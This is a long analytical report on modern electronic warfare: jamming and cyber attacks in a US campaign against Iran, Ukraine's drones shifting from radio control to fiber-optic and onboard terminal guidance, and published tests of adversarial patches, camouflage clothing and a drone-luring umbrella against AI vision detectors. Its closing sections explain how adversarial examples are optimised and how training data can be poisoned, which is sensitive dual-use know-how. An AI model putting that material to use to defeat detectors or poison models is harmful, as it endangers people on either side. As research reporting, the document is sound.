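The new American jamming aircraft, the EA-37B Compass Call, came too late to explain the opening success. It is a modified business jet that replaces the EC-130, the propeller aircraft named in the reports about Suter. Two landed in England on 31 March, a month into the war. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, soon confirmed their deployment, but on 2 April they had not yet reached the region, according to The Aviationist's *CENTCOM Confirms EA-37B Compass Call Deployed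 as Part of Operation Epic Fury* (2026). A ceasefire began about a week after they landed in England.

Until then, the old EC-130s had done the jamming, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New EA-37B Electronic Attack Planes Spotted in UK, Join Iran Fight*. The Air Force had only five EA-37Bs, two of them test aircraft, and Everstine's *U.S. Confirms Combat Deployment Of EA-37B* notes that it had not yet declared the type operational. Sending them anyway suggests that commanders wanted more jamming than they had, even after a month of bombing.

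### Iran kept firing

Caine said the cyber and space operations had left Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate, or respond effectively". In the same briefing, 57 hours into the war, he said American and allied defenses had already intercepted hundreds of Iranian ballistic missiles. Iran could evidently still respond, though perhaps less effectively than it had planned.

Long War Journal's *How to assess America’s 40 days of war against Iran* (2026), written by analysts at a hawkish Washington think tank, gives the fullest picture of the campaign up to the ceasefire. Iran's daily missile launches fell sharply in the first week but never stopped. Iran also reportedly fired more than 2,000 attack drones at the United Arab Emirates alone. The analysts think Iran had authorized local commanders to act without orders. A crew with that authority and the coordinates of an air base can fire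 at it without a working network, so hacking and jamming have less effect on a force that expects to lose its communications.

Caine reported in April that the campaign had destroyed more than 2,000 command posts and communications nodes. Yet on 7 April Iran struck a Saudi petrochemical complex at Jubail, in what it called a reply to attacks the day before on its own plants at Asaluyeh. Its leaders had about a day to learn what had been hit, choose a similar target and get an order to a launch crew. Long War Journal concludes that Iran's command system was at least partly working when the ceasefire began. It doesn't estimate when the effects of the first day's network attacks wore off, but the Jubail strike implies that they lasted less than six weeks.

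Estimates of what remained of Iran's missile force varied, and later ones were generally higher.

| When | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks into the war | More than 70% of ballistic missile launchers "neutralized" | JINSA |
| Early April | About half of launchers left | US intelligence, reported by CNN |
| After the ceasefire | 20–50% of launchers and a third to over half of missiles left | US and Israeli officials, cited by Long War Journal |
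| May | About 70% of mobile launchers and 70% of missiles left | US intelligence |

The first estimate is from JINSA, a pro-Israel American institute. Middle East Eye relayed the second, and the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the May figures. The estimates don't all count the same things. A launcher trapped in a collapsed tunnel counts as "neutralized" until someone digs it out, and Iran was digging out its bunkers in April. American analysts may also have corrected early estimates that were too optimistic.

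### Which aircraft the United States lost

If Iran's air defenses had stayed blind, they should have hit very little. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft reported lost or damaged by 5 October 2026. The list, sorted here by cause, shows that Iran hit few crewed aircraft in the air.

| Cause | Aircraft | Number |
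|---|---|---|
| Hit in flight, crewed | F-15E, A-10 and AH-64 helicopter lost; F-35A damaged | 4 |
| Drones lost, mostly to Iranian fire | 45 MQ-9s, 3 MQ-1s, 1 MQ-4C | 49 |
| Iranian strikes on air bases | 8 F-15s, 5 tankers, 1 A-10, 1 E-3 radar aircraft, all damaged | 15 |
| Friendly fire | 3 F-15Es | 3 |
| Destroyed by US forces during rescues | 2 MC-130Js, 4 AH-6 helicopters | 6 |
| Accident or unclear | 2 tankers, 2 helicopters | 4 |

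The count leaves out Israeli aircraft. Iran's army claimed in September to have hit more than 370 enemy aircraft, according to PressTV's *Iran Air Defense says 370 enemy aircraft struck in US-Israeli war* (2026). Israeli losses and small drones might account for some of the difference between the two figures, but the claim comes from Iranian state media and is weak evidence.

Four crewed aircraft is a small number for a campaign of this size, and the first, an F-35A, was not reported hit until 19 March. The network attack can't fully explain the weeks without a reported hit. American and Israeli forces had also struck more than 1,500 air defense targets by early April, and Caine estimated that about 80 percent of Iran's systems were gone. The heavy loss of MQ-9s shows that enough of the defense still worked to shoot down slow, visible drones. The Air Force had hoped to fly those drones where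 it didn't want to risk pilots, so the loss of 45 MQ-9s is partly why so few crews were lost.

Iran shot down the F-15E and the A-10 in early April, five weeks after the opening cyber and electronic attacks. Trump said a shoulder-fired, heat-seeking missile had hit the F-15E, and called it "a lucky hit", according to an April report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If he is right, attacking radars or networks could not have prevented the loss, because such missiles need neither. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center told the newspaper that such losses happen "when you have air superiority but don't have air supremacy".

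The distinction matters when judging Caine's claim. The Air Force defines air superiority as enough control to operate at a given time and place "without prohibitive interference". Roza (2026), in *What the Iran war is teaching the US about air superiority*, writes that even in the 1991 war against Iraq, two-thirds of the US Air Force aircraft shot down were below 12,000 feet, within reach of guns and heat-seeking missiles. A former military official told Defense One (2026) that air supremacy feels very different below 5,000 feet than at 25,000 or 30,000. The later losses were therefore compatible with local air superiority in the first days, but not with the claim by Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, that Iran had "no air defenses".

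Iran may also have kept some of its better missiles. UNN's *Iran's defenses weakened, but Tehran is still capable of striking* summarizes a *New York Times* report that Iran was hiding air defense systems in tunnels. A radar in a tunnel can't guide a missile, but it can't be jammed there either, and it can come out weeks later. Serbian crews waited in a similar way in 1999. In early April, photographers saw B-52 bombers leaving England with what appeared to be long-range cruise missiles. Long War Journal interprets this as a sign that the United States did not want to fly the bombers close to the surviving defenses.

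The fighting resumed at a lower level within weeks of the ceasefire. The Pentagon says Epic Fury ended on 5 May (LaPorta, *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict*), but US forces were striking Iranian radar sites again on 26 June (Sampson, 2026, *US strikes Iranian missile, drone, radar sites*). In July, Iran was attacking with a mix of drones and ballistic missiles while the United States ran short of interceptors, according to Turse (2026, *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses*). In mid-September, US officials said Iran had shot down at least two more MQ-1s in recent days.

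Bombs did most of the lasting damage and accounted for most of the cost. The DoD Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury Lead Inspector General Report to the United States Congress* (2026) puts the total at $33.4 billion by 29 June, including $22.3 billion for munitions and $3.7 billion for lost equipment.

Iran also attacked American sensors, mostly with missiles and drones. By 1 April it had struck radars, satellite communications and important aircraft at bases in five Gulf countries, according to *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026). The damaged E-3 was a flying radar that warns and directs other aircraft. *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to ‘evolve’* (Novelly, 2026) reports that a senior US general confirmed in August that Iran had hit key radars. Iran evidently agreed with Greenert that an enemy's sensors are worth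 attacking, though it relied on weapons that do more lasting damage than jamming.

### From secrecy to press conferences

Governments used to say nothing about attacks like these. Cyber Command began work in 2010 but did not publicly acknowledge an offensive operation until 2016, when it disrupted the Islamic State's online propaganda. Britain first acknowledged one in 2018, also against the Islamic State. Williams calls Trump's decision to take credit for the Caracas blackout unprecedented. Matishak, in *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*, describes Caine's March briefing as the most public acknowledgment yet of Cyber Command's role in a major operation.

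The evidence is better in one respect than it was after Israel's 2007 raid on Syria, when outsiders had to guess whether Israel had used a network attack at all. The United States has confirmed that Cyber Command took part in all three operations, but it has not released a target, a duration or a measure of success for any of them. Officials also benefit if future enemies believe that their radars may fail at any moment. In January 2026, senators who had received secret briefings on Iran and Venezuela were still asking for more information that they could share with the public.

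Hurel sees a conflict between this wish to impress and the usual reasons for secrecy, since an enemy who learns of an intrusion can close the way in. A vague boast, such as saying that "expertise" turned off the lights, tells Venezuela much less than naming the device would, though it may still prompt a search.

### Planning a hack like a bomb

The Pentagon has also changed how it plans these attacks. Brigadier General Ryan Messer of the Joint Staff told senators in January 2026 that the staff had spent six months building a "non-kinetic effects cell". Non-kinetic attacks, such as hacking and jamming, work without physical impact, and the cell's job is to build them into every operation from the start. Messer recalled that early in his career, the people who did this worked in a dark back room, and planners rarely consulted them until they wanted to "sprinkle" some electronic effects onto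 a finished plan.

Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting head of Cyber Command, told the same hearing that the military now treats "a cyber capability just like we would a kinetic capability". This is plausible as a description of planning. Hackers, jammers and bombers seem to have followed one timetable in the Caracas operation, and an hour-long disruption is much more useful when the helicopters arrive within that hour.

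It is less convincing as a description of the weapons themselves. A bomb that destroys one radar will destroy another of the same type, and a satellite image can usually confirm the result. A network attack depends on access to a particular system, and the owner may change that system the day before the attack. A commander can put both in the same plan but can't expect the network attack to be as reliable as the bomb. Hurel argues that network attacks are hard to scale and calibrate, and that bombing infrastructure is more certain to work once a military operation has begun.

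Erica Lonergan, a former director of the Cyberspace Solarium, a US cyber policy commission, called Iran and Venezuela "ideal use cases" for cyber operations in support of conventional forces. She welcomes the newly routine use of such operations because it treats hacking as an ordinary military tool. But she told The Record that she "would not generalize from these cases" to a conflict with an adversary like China.

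Her caution is consistent with the accounts from Messer and Hartman, who were describing how the United States now plans, not predicting how China's defenses would hold up. Iran's air defenses had taken heavy damage in June 2025, and Venezuela left launchers in the open. The United States chose the date of all three operations, and Caine said that parts of the Epic Fury plan had taken years to prepare. Against China, the United States might have to respond to an attack whose timing it didn't choose. Modern War Institute adds that the gap between American and Chinese conventional forces is much smaller than the gap between their elite units, so a special forces raid is weak evidence of how a large war would go. The more capable the defender, the more a plan needs a backup in case the hack fails, like the one already in the air over Caracas.

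## Ukraine's drones: how jamming pushes weapons toward autonomy

In Venezuela and in the first strikes on Iran, American jamming and hacking needed to work for only a few hours. On the front line in Ukraine, both sides jam each other's drones every day, and they have had years to find ways around the jamming. They have changed frequencies, replaced the radio with a cable, and let the drone steer itself after the pilot loses contact. If self-steering becomes the main solution, successful jamming will have helped to spread weapons that depend less on people.

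Most of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot wearing video goggles flies into the target. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that by 2025 Ukraine was building 4.5 million a year and using more than 200,000 a month.

### Two radio links

An FPV drone depends on two radio links. The control link carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and the video link carries the camera's picture back to the pilot's goggles. If the enemy jams the control link, the drone stops responding and often crashes, even if the pilot can still see where it is going. If the enemy jams the video link, the drone still responds to commands, but the pilot can't see where to steer it. Many of these drones have no satellite navigation receiver, so false navigation signals don't affect them.

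To break a drone's control link, a jammer has to overpower the pilot's signal at the drone's receiver. Both signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a jammer beside the target becomes more effective as the drone approaches. If the pilot is 10 km from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 200 meters from it, the jammer is 50 times closer and its signal arrives 2,500 times stronger. A small portable jammer can therefore protect a single vehicle. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Russia protects valuable equipment with jammers that reach about 200 to 300 meters, and uses larger transmitters to cover much wider areas.

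The video receiver is with the pilot, usually kilometers behind the front. But the drone sends its video from a small transmitter over a wide band of frequencies, so the signal is easy to find and drown out. Schwennesen reports in *Eyewitness to war* that Russian jammers scan for it from high ground well behind the front. They try to fill the pilot's screen with static rather than take over the drone.

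Hills and buildings can break both links, even without jamming, when they come between a descending drone and its pilot. Jajcay (2025) reports in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* that some pilots respond by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and hoping momentum will carry it there.

### How many drones jamming stops

Jajcay, a former Slovak army officer, spent six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025 and counted its sorties. Russian jamming brought down 31 percent of them, just over half of all failures. Ukraine's own jammers caused another 3 percent to fail, and interference from other drones at least 3 percent more. In 43 percent, the drone hit its target and exploded.

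Those figures cover one team in one sector, but Jajcay had no product to sell and counted failures as well as hits. They leave out missions that the team declined because of weather, technical faults or known jamming. With those included, the success rate falls to between 20 and 30 percent. The team would have lost fewer drones, though, if its commanders hadn't sometimes insisted on flying into known jamming. The Russians also couldn't fly their own drones while their jammers were on.

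Ukraine claims a much higher rate for its own jamming. According to InternetUA's *Дешевше, ніж Patriot* (2026), officers told the *Wall Street Journal* that Lima, the network that spoofs missiles around Kyiv, can jam 70 to 95 percent of the radio-controlled drones detected in the unit's sector. The claim excludes undetected drones and drones that don't use radio. Like the claims about missiles, it comes from the military that runs the system. Lima mainly protects cities and infrastructure, and front-line troops need something cheaper, so its success rate is weak evidence of how well a soldier's portable jammer would work.

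### Changing frequencies

The easiest response to jamming is to change frequency. A noise jammer that must cover twice the bandwidth can put only half as much power on each frequency, so a drone that can use many channels is harder to jam. Schwennesen visited a Ukrainian strike unit's workshop in January 2026 and found that control links had become remarkably resistant to jamming. The unit's receivers, adapted from hobby equipment, warn of jamming and switch channels automatically.

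Jajcay's team had been much worse off a year earlier. It used cheap analog radios, and as many as a dozen teams shared a handful of frequencies, so a crew sometimes waited half an hour for a free one. But Schwennesen describes an elite unit's equipment and gives no loss figures, so ordinary units may not have improved as much.

Video is harder to protect. Ukrainian engineers move it to frequencies that ordinary drone equipment doesn't use, or relay it through other transmitters. Digital video resists jamming better, but it costs more and arrives later. Schwennesen compares delays of 20 and 100 milliseconds. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers about half a meter in the first and nearly 3 meters in the second, which is enough to miss a doorway. Most front-line FPV pilots therefore still use analog video. Russia has responded to the new frequencies with high-power jammers that cover broad bands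 along much of the front, at great expense. Schwennesen expects neither side to gain a decisive advantage.

### A cable instead of a radio

A fiber-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it, which carries commands and video as light. It has no radio link to jam, and the picture stays clear all the way to the target. Because it has no radio transmitter draining its battery, the drone can also land beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle. The title of Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works* comes from a Ukrainian commander who used to jam Russia's drones.

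A fiber-optic drone's cable can snag on obstacles, and the pilot can't circle a target or double back without risking a tangle. Several pilots told Jajcay that they avoided fiber-optic drones for these reasons. The spool also takes up room and adds weight. Ukrainian engineers told Schwennesen that they were trying to fit electronics into its hollow core. They said Russia reportedly packs explosives there, but the surrounding fiber dampens the blast.

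In 2025 a drone with 10 km of cable cost about twice as much as a radio model with similar range. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50 km spool has since risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while a radio-controlled FPV can cost as little as $350. Both sides buy most of their cable from China, often from the same suppliers.

Neither side has found an electronic way to stop drones guided by fiber-optic cable, so both have adopted them. Sources disagree about which side relies on them more. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) says that 32 percent of Ukraine's drones and 24 percent of Russia's use fiber, whereas The Kyiv Independent says that Ukraine relies on it far less than Russia does. The second account fits better with other reports that Russia invested heavily in these drones and produced them on a large scale.

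### Steering without the pilot

The third reply is to have a small computer on the drone handle terminal guidance, the steering of a weapon in the last part of its flight. The pilot finds a target through the camera and confirms it. The computer then tracks the target from frame to frame and steers toward it, so the drone can continue if both radio links fail. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a drone that repeatedly lost its signal on the way in. Its display showed that it was waiting for a target to be confirmed, then changed from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flew the rest of the way on its own.

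One widely used module, the TFL-1 from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, takes over from the pilot for the last 400 to 500 meters, according to RBC-Ukraine. Other systems can lock on from about a kilometer. Since the small Russian jammers reach only 200 to 300 meters, the pilot can choose the target before the drone enters the jammed area. At 100 km/h, the drone then crosses the last 300 meters in about 11 seconds. Some drones can also get through jamming farther from the target by using a cruise mode that holds their height, speed and direction until the pilot regains contact.

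The module costs about $70 and adds 10 to 20 percent to the price of a drone, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025). It also shortens training. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use such systems in 30 minutes to a day, whereas Jajcay says training a highly proficient FPV pilot can take months.

The pilot gives up some precision in return. The system can usually hit a tank but not necessarily its weakest point, and it struggles with targets that fill only a few pixels. Once the links are gone, the pilot can't correct the drone's course or call off the attack. Russia has responded partly by building similar drones. Its Tyuvik attack drone also steers itself to a target the operator has chosen. ISW, an American think tank, reports that the Tyuvik went into serial production in May 2025. Russian forces have also repainted equipment to confuse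 machine vision, and they hunt Ukrainian drone pilots, who still have to work near the front.

### Hit rates and how far guidance has spread

All the published figures show a large improvement, but none comes from a test that compared the same crews with and without the module.

| Source of the figures | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers | 10–20% | 70–80% |
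| DroneXL, preliminary data from one brigade | 20% | 80% |
| RBC-Ukraine, citing *Le Monde*, first test launches | Not given | 10 out of 10 |
| Jajcay's team, 2024–2025 | 43% | Not given |

Manufacturers benefit from these numbers, and a brigade that gets new equipment early may have better pilots or choose easier targets. *FPV at the price of a smartphone*, from razomua.media, reports the more modest claim that the TFL-1 makes strikes two to four times as effective.

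Jajcay's count offers a rough check. Of every 100 sorties his team flew, 63 were not lost to jamming or interference, and 43 of those hit. At that rate, the team would have hit with 68 percent of its sorties if it had lost none to jamming or interference. Reaching 70 to 80 percent would therefore require guidance to prevent nearly all the radio losses and some piloting errors. That is optimistic but possible, because the computer also takes over the hardest part of the flying.

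Even a small gain in hit rate would justify buying the module. Jajcay puts the cost of a sortie at about $500, or about $1,160 per hit at his team's hit rate of 43 percent. A $70 module would pay for itself if it raised the rate to 49 percent. At 75 percent, each hit would cost $760.

These economics probably explain why the technology spread quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million it contracted that year. *Drone Wars*, a newsletter by the British politician Tugendhat, says Ukraine planned for half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have some AI guidance. DroneXL (2026) says terminal guidance was already standard practice across Ukraine's FPV fleet by October 2025, but no published count shows what share of the drones flown in 2026 had it.

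In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) writes that Ukraine began using AI targeting at large scale on FPVs in 2025 and on larger, fixed-wing "middle strike" drones in 2026. Axe argues that AI targeting largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay had described. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defense source who told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of one such drone, the American-developed Hornet, in three months. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, cites analysts' assessment that drones in this class made 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. The two figures cover different months and targets, so they can't be used to calculate a hit rate, but they do show that outsiders can confirm only a small part of what these drones do.

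None of this needs the most advanced computers. Gupta and Reddie (2026) note in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine runs models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The models run on boards roughly 14 times less powerful than a leading data-center chip. Gupta and Reddie conclude that export limits on top-end chips leave this kind of weapon largely unaffected.

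### Holding a target and choosing one

A drone that follows a tank its pilot has picked does a much simpler job than one that searches an area and decides what to attack. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Terminal guidance doesn't meet that definition, because a person has already selected the target. Ukraine's Arms Monitor lists terminal guidance, which is in serial production, as the first stage of The Fourth Law's plans and "Autonomous Search and Destroy" as the third.

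The developers and soldiers interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* agree that neither side has made the full sequence reliable. A Ukrainian drone officer said that AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets, including tanks, that human pilots could see. A false match could be worse, because the drone might attack its own side or civilians. DroneXL reports that Ukraine has people choose the targets for deep strikes because those drones spend hours over civilian areas.

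The Hornet may be closer to full autonomy. Janes describes an optical system for "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets", while RSIS says such drones home in semi-autonomously. Neither description makes clear whether an operator must approve each target. If a drone can already detect, track and attack targets, a rule or a software setting may be all that keeps a person in the decision, and either would be much easier to change than the hardware.

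### Does jamming cause autonomy?

The claim is that jamming makes radio-controlled weapons fail, so militaries buy weapons that need no link to a human. Those weapons hit more often, so militaries buy more of them, and the enemy copies them. On this account, every improvement in electronic attack makes people lose control of the weapons sooner. Ukraine and Russia adopted terminal guidance while jamming was bringing down a large share of their drones, which is consistent with the claim. Developers on the Ukrainian side also name resistance to jamming as the first advantage of autonomy.

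Fiber-optic drones show that jamming does not always push weapons toward autonomy. They resist jamming completely and keep a human in control until impact. Jamming gives militaries a reason to remove the radio, but they can keep the pilot if they have another way to reach the drone. The choice between a cable and an onboard computer depends on price, range and handling. A $70 computer module saves much more money when a spool of cable costs $2,500 than when it costs $300. A shortage of Chinese cable could therefore encourage autonomy as much as a better Russian jammer would. A cable is hardly practical at the Hornet's range of more than 200 km, so the alternatives are an onboard computer or a radio link through relays or mobile phone networks, which the enemy can try to jam.

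Jamming probably sped up the adoption of terminal guidance considerably, but there would be demand for it even without jamming. Terminal guidance also helps when a hill blocks the signal, the target is moving, or the pilot is tired or badly trained. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and a developer in its National Guard told Euromaidan Press that autonomy could let one operator strike several targets at once.

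How far jamming pushes drones toward autonomy may depend on its range. A jammer that reaches 300 meters favors drones that can hold a target, because the pilot still has time to choose one before losing the link. If a jammer breaks the link 10 km out, the pilot has no target to choose yet. A drone that can't regain contact or use a cable must then find its own target or go to a location chosen before launch. Stronger long-range jamming would create more pressure to let machines choose targets than the small jammers on Russian vehicles do. Most of the published evidence from Ukraine so far concerns drones that hold a target the pilot has already chosen.

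### Jet-powered drones, where speed still pays

Russia has meanwhile had success with faster drones. Since late summer 2026 it has launched thousands of jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones, successors to the propeller-driven Shahed. Ukraine stops far fewer of them than of the older type.

| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered drones stopped | Other drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| September | About 55% of 2,730 | Not given |
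| One week in late November | 77% | 91% |
| 6 December | At least 80% | 95–100% for ordinary Shaheds, depending on weather |

The first and last rows come from President Zelensky and Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, as reported in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026). The middle row comes from *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026), which reports that 255 jet drones and roughly 70 others got past the defenses that week. The two percentages may not be strictly comparable, because Ukraine reported the jet drones as shot down and the others as "neutralized", which can include jamming.

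Speed leaves the defenders very little time. In *With Kyiv's air defense crews as they race to keep up* (Moroziuk, 2026), a machine gunner outside Kyiv said he had five seconds to engage a target, and a soldier with shoulder-fired missiles said some targets crossed his zone in 20 seconds. Crews can hear a propeller drone coming, but by the time they hear a jet-powered one, it is almost overhead. The Geran-5 flies 150 km/h faster than the Geran-4, so Ukraine's interceptor drones have to meet it head-on instead of chasing it. An engineer quoted in *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia's jet-powered Geran-5 drones* (Rushton, 2026) called this "a much harder problem to solve".

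The jets have advantages besides speed. They fly higher, and Russia can build an estimated 3,000 a month. Vivdych (2026), in *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past*, reports ISW's assessment that some may also be quiet enough on their final approach to get past Ukraine's acoustic sensors. Still, the soldiers' accounts strongly suggest that speed is an important part of the difference.

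The share of jet drones that got through fell from about 45 percent in September to 20 percent or less in early December. Ukraine achieved this largely with its own fast aircraft. F-16s account for 40 percent of the jet drones it downs, but it is short of missiles for them. *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (Kullab and Yurchuk, 2026) reports that Ukrainian manufacturers are also building jet-powered interceptors and training AI to guide the chase. Faster targets can therefore encourage autonomy too, because a human pilot may not react quickly enough. Russia evidently still thinks speed is worth buying, since Zelensky said that internal Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*).

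### Radars on the way to Moscow

Ukraine has also used drones to attack Russia's sensors with explosives. StrategyPage's *Russia* (2026) reported in July that drones had taken down several air defense radars, letting Ukrainian drones fly deep into Russia toward Moscow. It presents this as a historic first, though India had attacked Pakistani radars with drones in May 2025. The report is the only source for the operation, so the number of radars and the effect on later drones remain uncertain.

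Only about 10 percent of Ukrainian strike drones reach well-defended targets, according to RUSI research reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. At that rate, Ukraine needs about ten drones for each one that arrives. Opening a gap in Russian air defenses that doubled the rate would halve that number until Russia brought in another radar.

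## Tests of attacks on AI sensors

Eight US Marines evaded an AI camera without jamming or hacking it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had developed the camera to warn troops of people approaching in cities. For six days the Marines walked around in front of it so that it could learn what people looked like. On the seventh, they tried to get close enough to touch it. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one held a fir tree in front of him. The camera detected none of the eight, according to Phil Root, a DARPA official. Paul Scharre, who writes about military AI, tells the story in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task and Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it.

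Scharre told Task and Purpose that the test did not show what AI could do even in 2023, and vision models have improved a great deal since then. The story also rests on one official's memory of an informal contest. The system failed because it had learned to recognize people walking, and its training had not included somersaults. That weakness still matters because Ukraine and Russia now put machine vision on attack drones to get past jamming, so each side has a reason to look for tricks like the cardboard box that would fool the other's drones.

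### Why trained models make these mistakes

Engineers train a machine-learning detector to recognize tanks by showing it many labeled images, without giving it a definition of a tank. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The model then responds to whatever distinguished tanks from everything else in those images, which may include texture, shadow or the road underneath. An opponent can disturb or imitate those patterns without impairing the camera.

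An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong, often in a way that wouldn't fool a person. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a stop sign with visual alterations that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, write the attacker's task as

maximize L(f(x + δ), y), with δ restricted to changes the attacker can make

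where x is the image, δ the change, f the model, y the correct answer and L a measure of how wrong the model is. Someone who has a copy of the model can search for a good δ by computer before going anywhere near the real sensor.

A simplified model shows why this works so much better than noise. Suppose the score for "tank" is a weighted sum of all the values in the image, with weights of similar size. A color image 320 pixels square has 307,200 values. If the attacker changes each one slightly in the direction that lowers the score, the changes add up. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of values, which is about 554. The attacker's changes therefore move the score about 554 times as far as noise of the same strength typically does. Real detectors are more complicated. Attackers also can't alter every pixel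 outdoors, so in physical tests they print a patch that changes a small part of the image a lot.

A physical decoy makes the model detect a target that isn't there. Armies have long built dummy vehicles to fool pilots and photo analysts. A decoy for a machine has to match what the model learned, so it may not need to fool a person. If the weapon also has a thermal camera, the decoy needs a plausible heat source.

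An attacker can poison a model before the weapon is used by adding altered or mislabeled images to its training data. The finished model then makes mistakes that help the attacker, perhaps only when a certain marking is in view. This may require breaking into a computer, but not always. For example, if an army retrains its drones on footage from the front, its enemy can stage some of the scenes in that footage.

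### A patch on a car roof

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patches against YOLOv3, a widely used detector that they had trained to find cars from above. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector. One patch, about 1.2 by 0.8 meters, covered much of the car's roof. The other design was three strips, each 3.2 meters long, laid around the car.

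| Patch | Detector accuracy on screen (56% with no patch) | Accuracy with a random pattern instead | Confidence left outdoors, street scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 6% | 20% | 20–34% |
| Around the car | 7% | 27% | 43–75% |

The accuracy figures are mean average precision, a standard score that penalizes both missed cars and false alarms. The last column compares the detector's average confidence score for a car with the printed patch to its score without the patch. If a car normally scored 0.9, the roof patch would have cut that to between 0.18 and 0.31, low enough for many systems to discard the detection. The strips would have cut it to between 0.39 and 0.67.

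In computer tests, the strips reduced the detector's confidence by 86 percent and the roof patch reduced it by 73 percent. Choosing a design from these results alone would have been a mistake, because the strips did worse than the patch outdoors. Small errors in placement and changes in the viewing angle probably spoiled the strips' effect, whereas the patch moved with the car.

Much of the drop in accuracy apparently came from covering the car's roof with something unfamiliar, which a tarpaulin might also do, although Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimized patterns. A random pattern cut accuracy from 56 percent to 20, nearly three-quarters of the drop that the optimized patch caused. Optimizing the pattern mattered more for confidence, which fell by 73 percent with the optimized pattern and 29 percent with the random one. Simulated bad weather alone reduced accuracy on unpatched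 cars to 34 percent.

The outdoor tests used three cars and cameras only 40 to 60 meters up. In a car park, the roof patch left as little as 21 percent of the detector's confidence in shade but up to 75 percent in direct sun. Woo and Lee credit their outdoor table to an earlier study, Du, Chen and colleagues' *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), so those results may be five years old. They did not test any defenses.

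### Clothes that hide a person

In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a clothing pattern to hide a person from a drone. They used colors from military camouflage so that the clothes would not stand out to human observers either. In computer tests with people in many poses, the detector they designed the pattern to fool missed the wearer 93 percent of the time. The same detector missed wearers of four older patterns between 3 and 43 percent of the time.

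The attacker needs full knowledge of one detector, but not necessarily the one on the drone. The pattern also fooled seven detectors it was not designed for, at rates from 40 to 96 percent. A pattern that Yan and colleagues designed against a different detector, YOLOv8, fooled it 67 percent of the time and the others 14 to 79 percent of the time. An attacker who has to guess which detector the enemy uses could therefore succeed often or rarely.

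They then printed the first pattern on a long-sleeved shirt and trousers and filmed the wearer outdoors from a drone. They report that it still worked as the pose, angle and distance changed, but they give the success rates only in a chart. They designed the pattern for viewing angles of 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal. A drone 100 meters up is at those angles only when it is more than 300 meters away from the person, so the test gives little evidence of how well the pattern works against a drone directly overhead.

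### An umbrella that pulls drones closer

Some drones can follow a person at a fixed distance. The tracking software draws a box around the person in each video frame, and the drone moves forward or back to keep the box the same size. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, printed a pattern on an umbrella that made the tracker draw a smaller box inside the umbrella. The drone reacted as if the person were walking away and came closer. Because apparent height is inversely proportional to distance, a box of half the proper height brings the drone to about half the distance. The pattern had to keep working as the drone approached.

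On recorded video, the umbrella succeeded 54 percent of the time on average across four trackers, by a strict measure that averages over easy and hard criteria. An umbrella printed with a plain photograph of the person succeeded 36 percent of the time. When both the person and the place were new, the pattern's success rate fell to 34 percent. The pattern succeeded every time in real flights against a drone that Xie and colleagues had built, which used a tracker they knew completely. A drone corrects its distance many times during a flight, so a pattern that fails on many individual frames can still succeed over the whole flight.

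The umbrella also worked on three commercial drones, two made by DJI and one by HoverAir, though Xie and colleagues had no knowledge of their software. They used it to capture or crash drones. This is the best evidence among these tests that an outsider can fool a finished product, but the drones were consumer models that follow people from within about 20 meters. The attack is probably useful to militaries only against small reconnaissance drones, because pulling an attack drone closer would help it reach its target.

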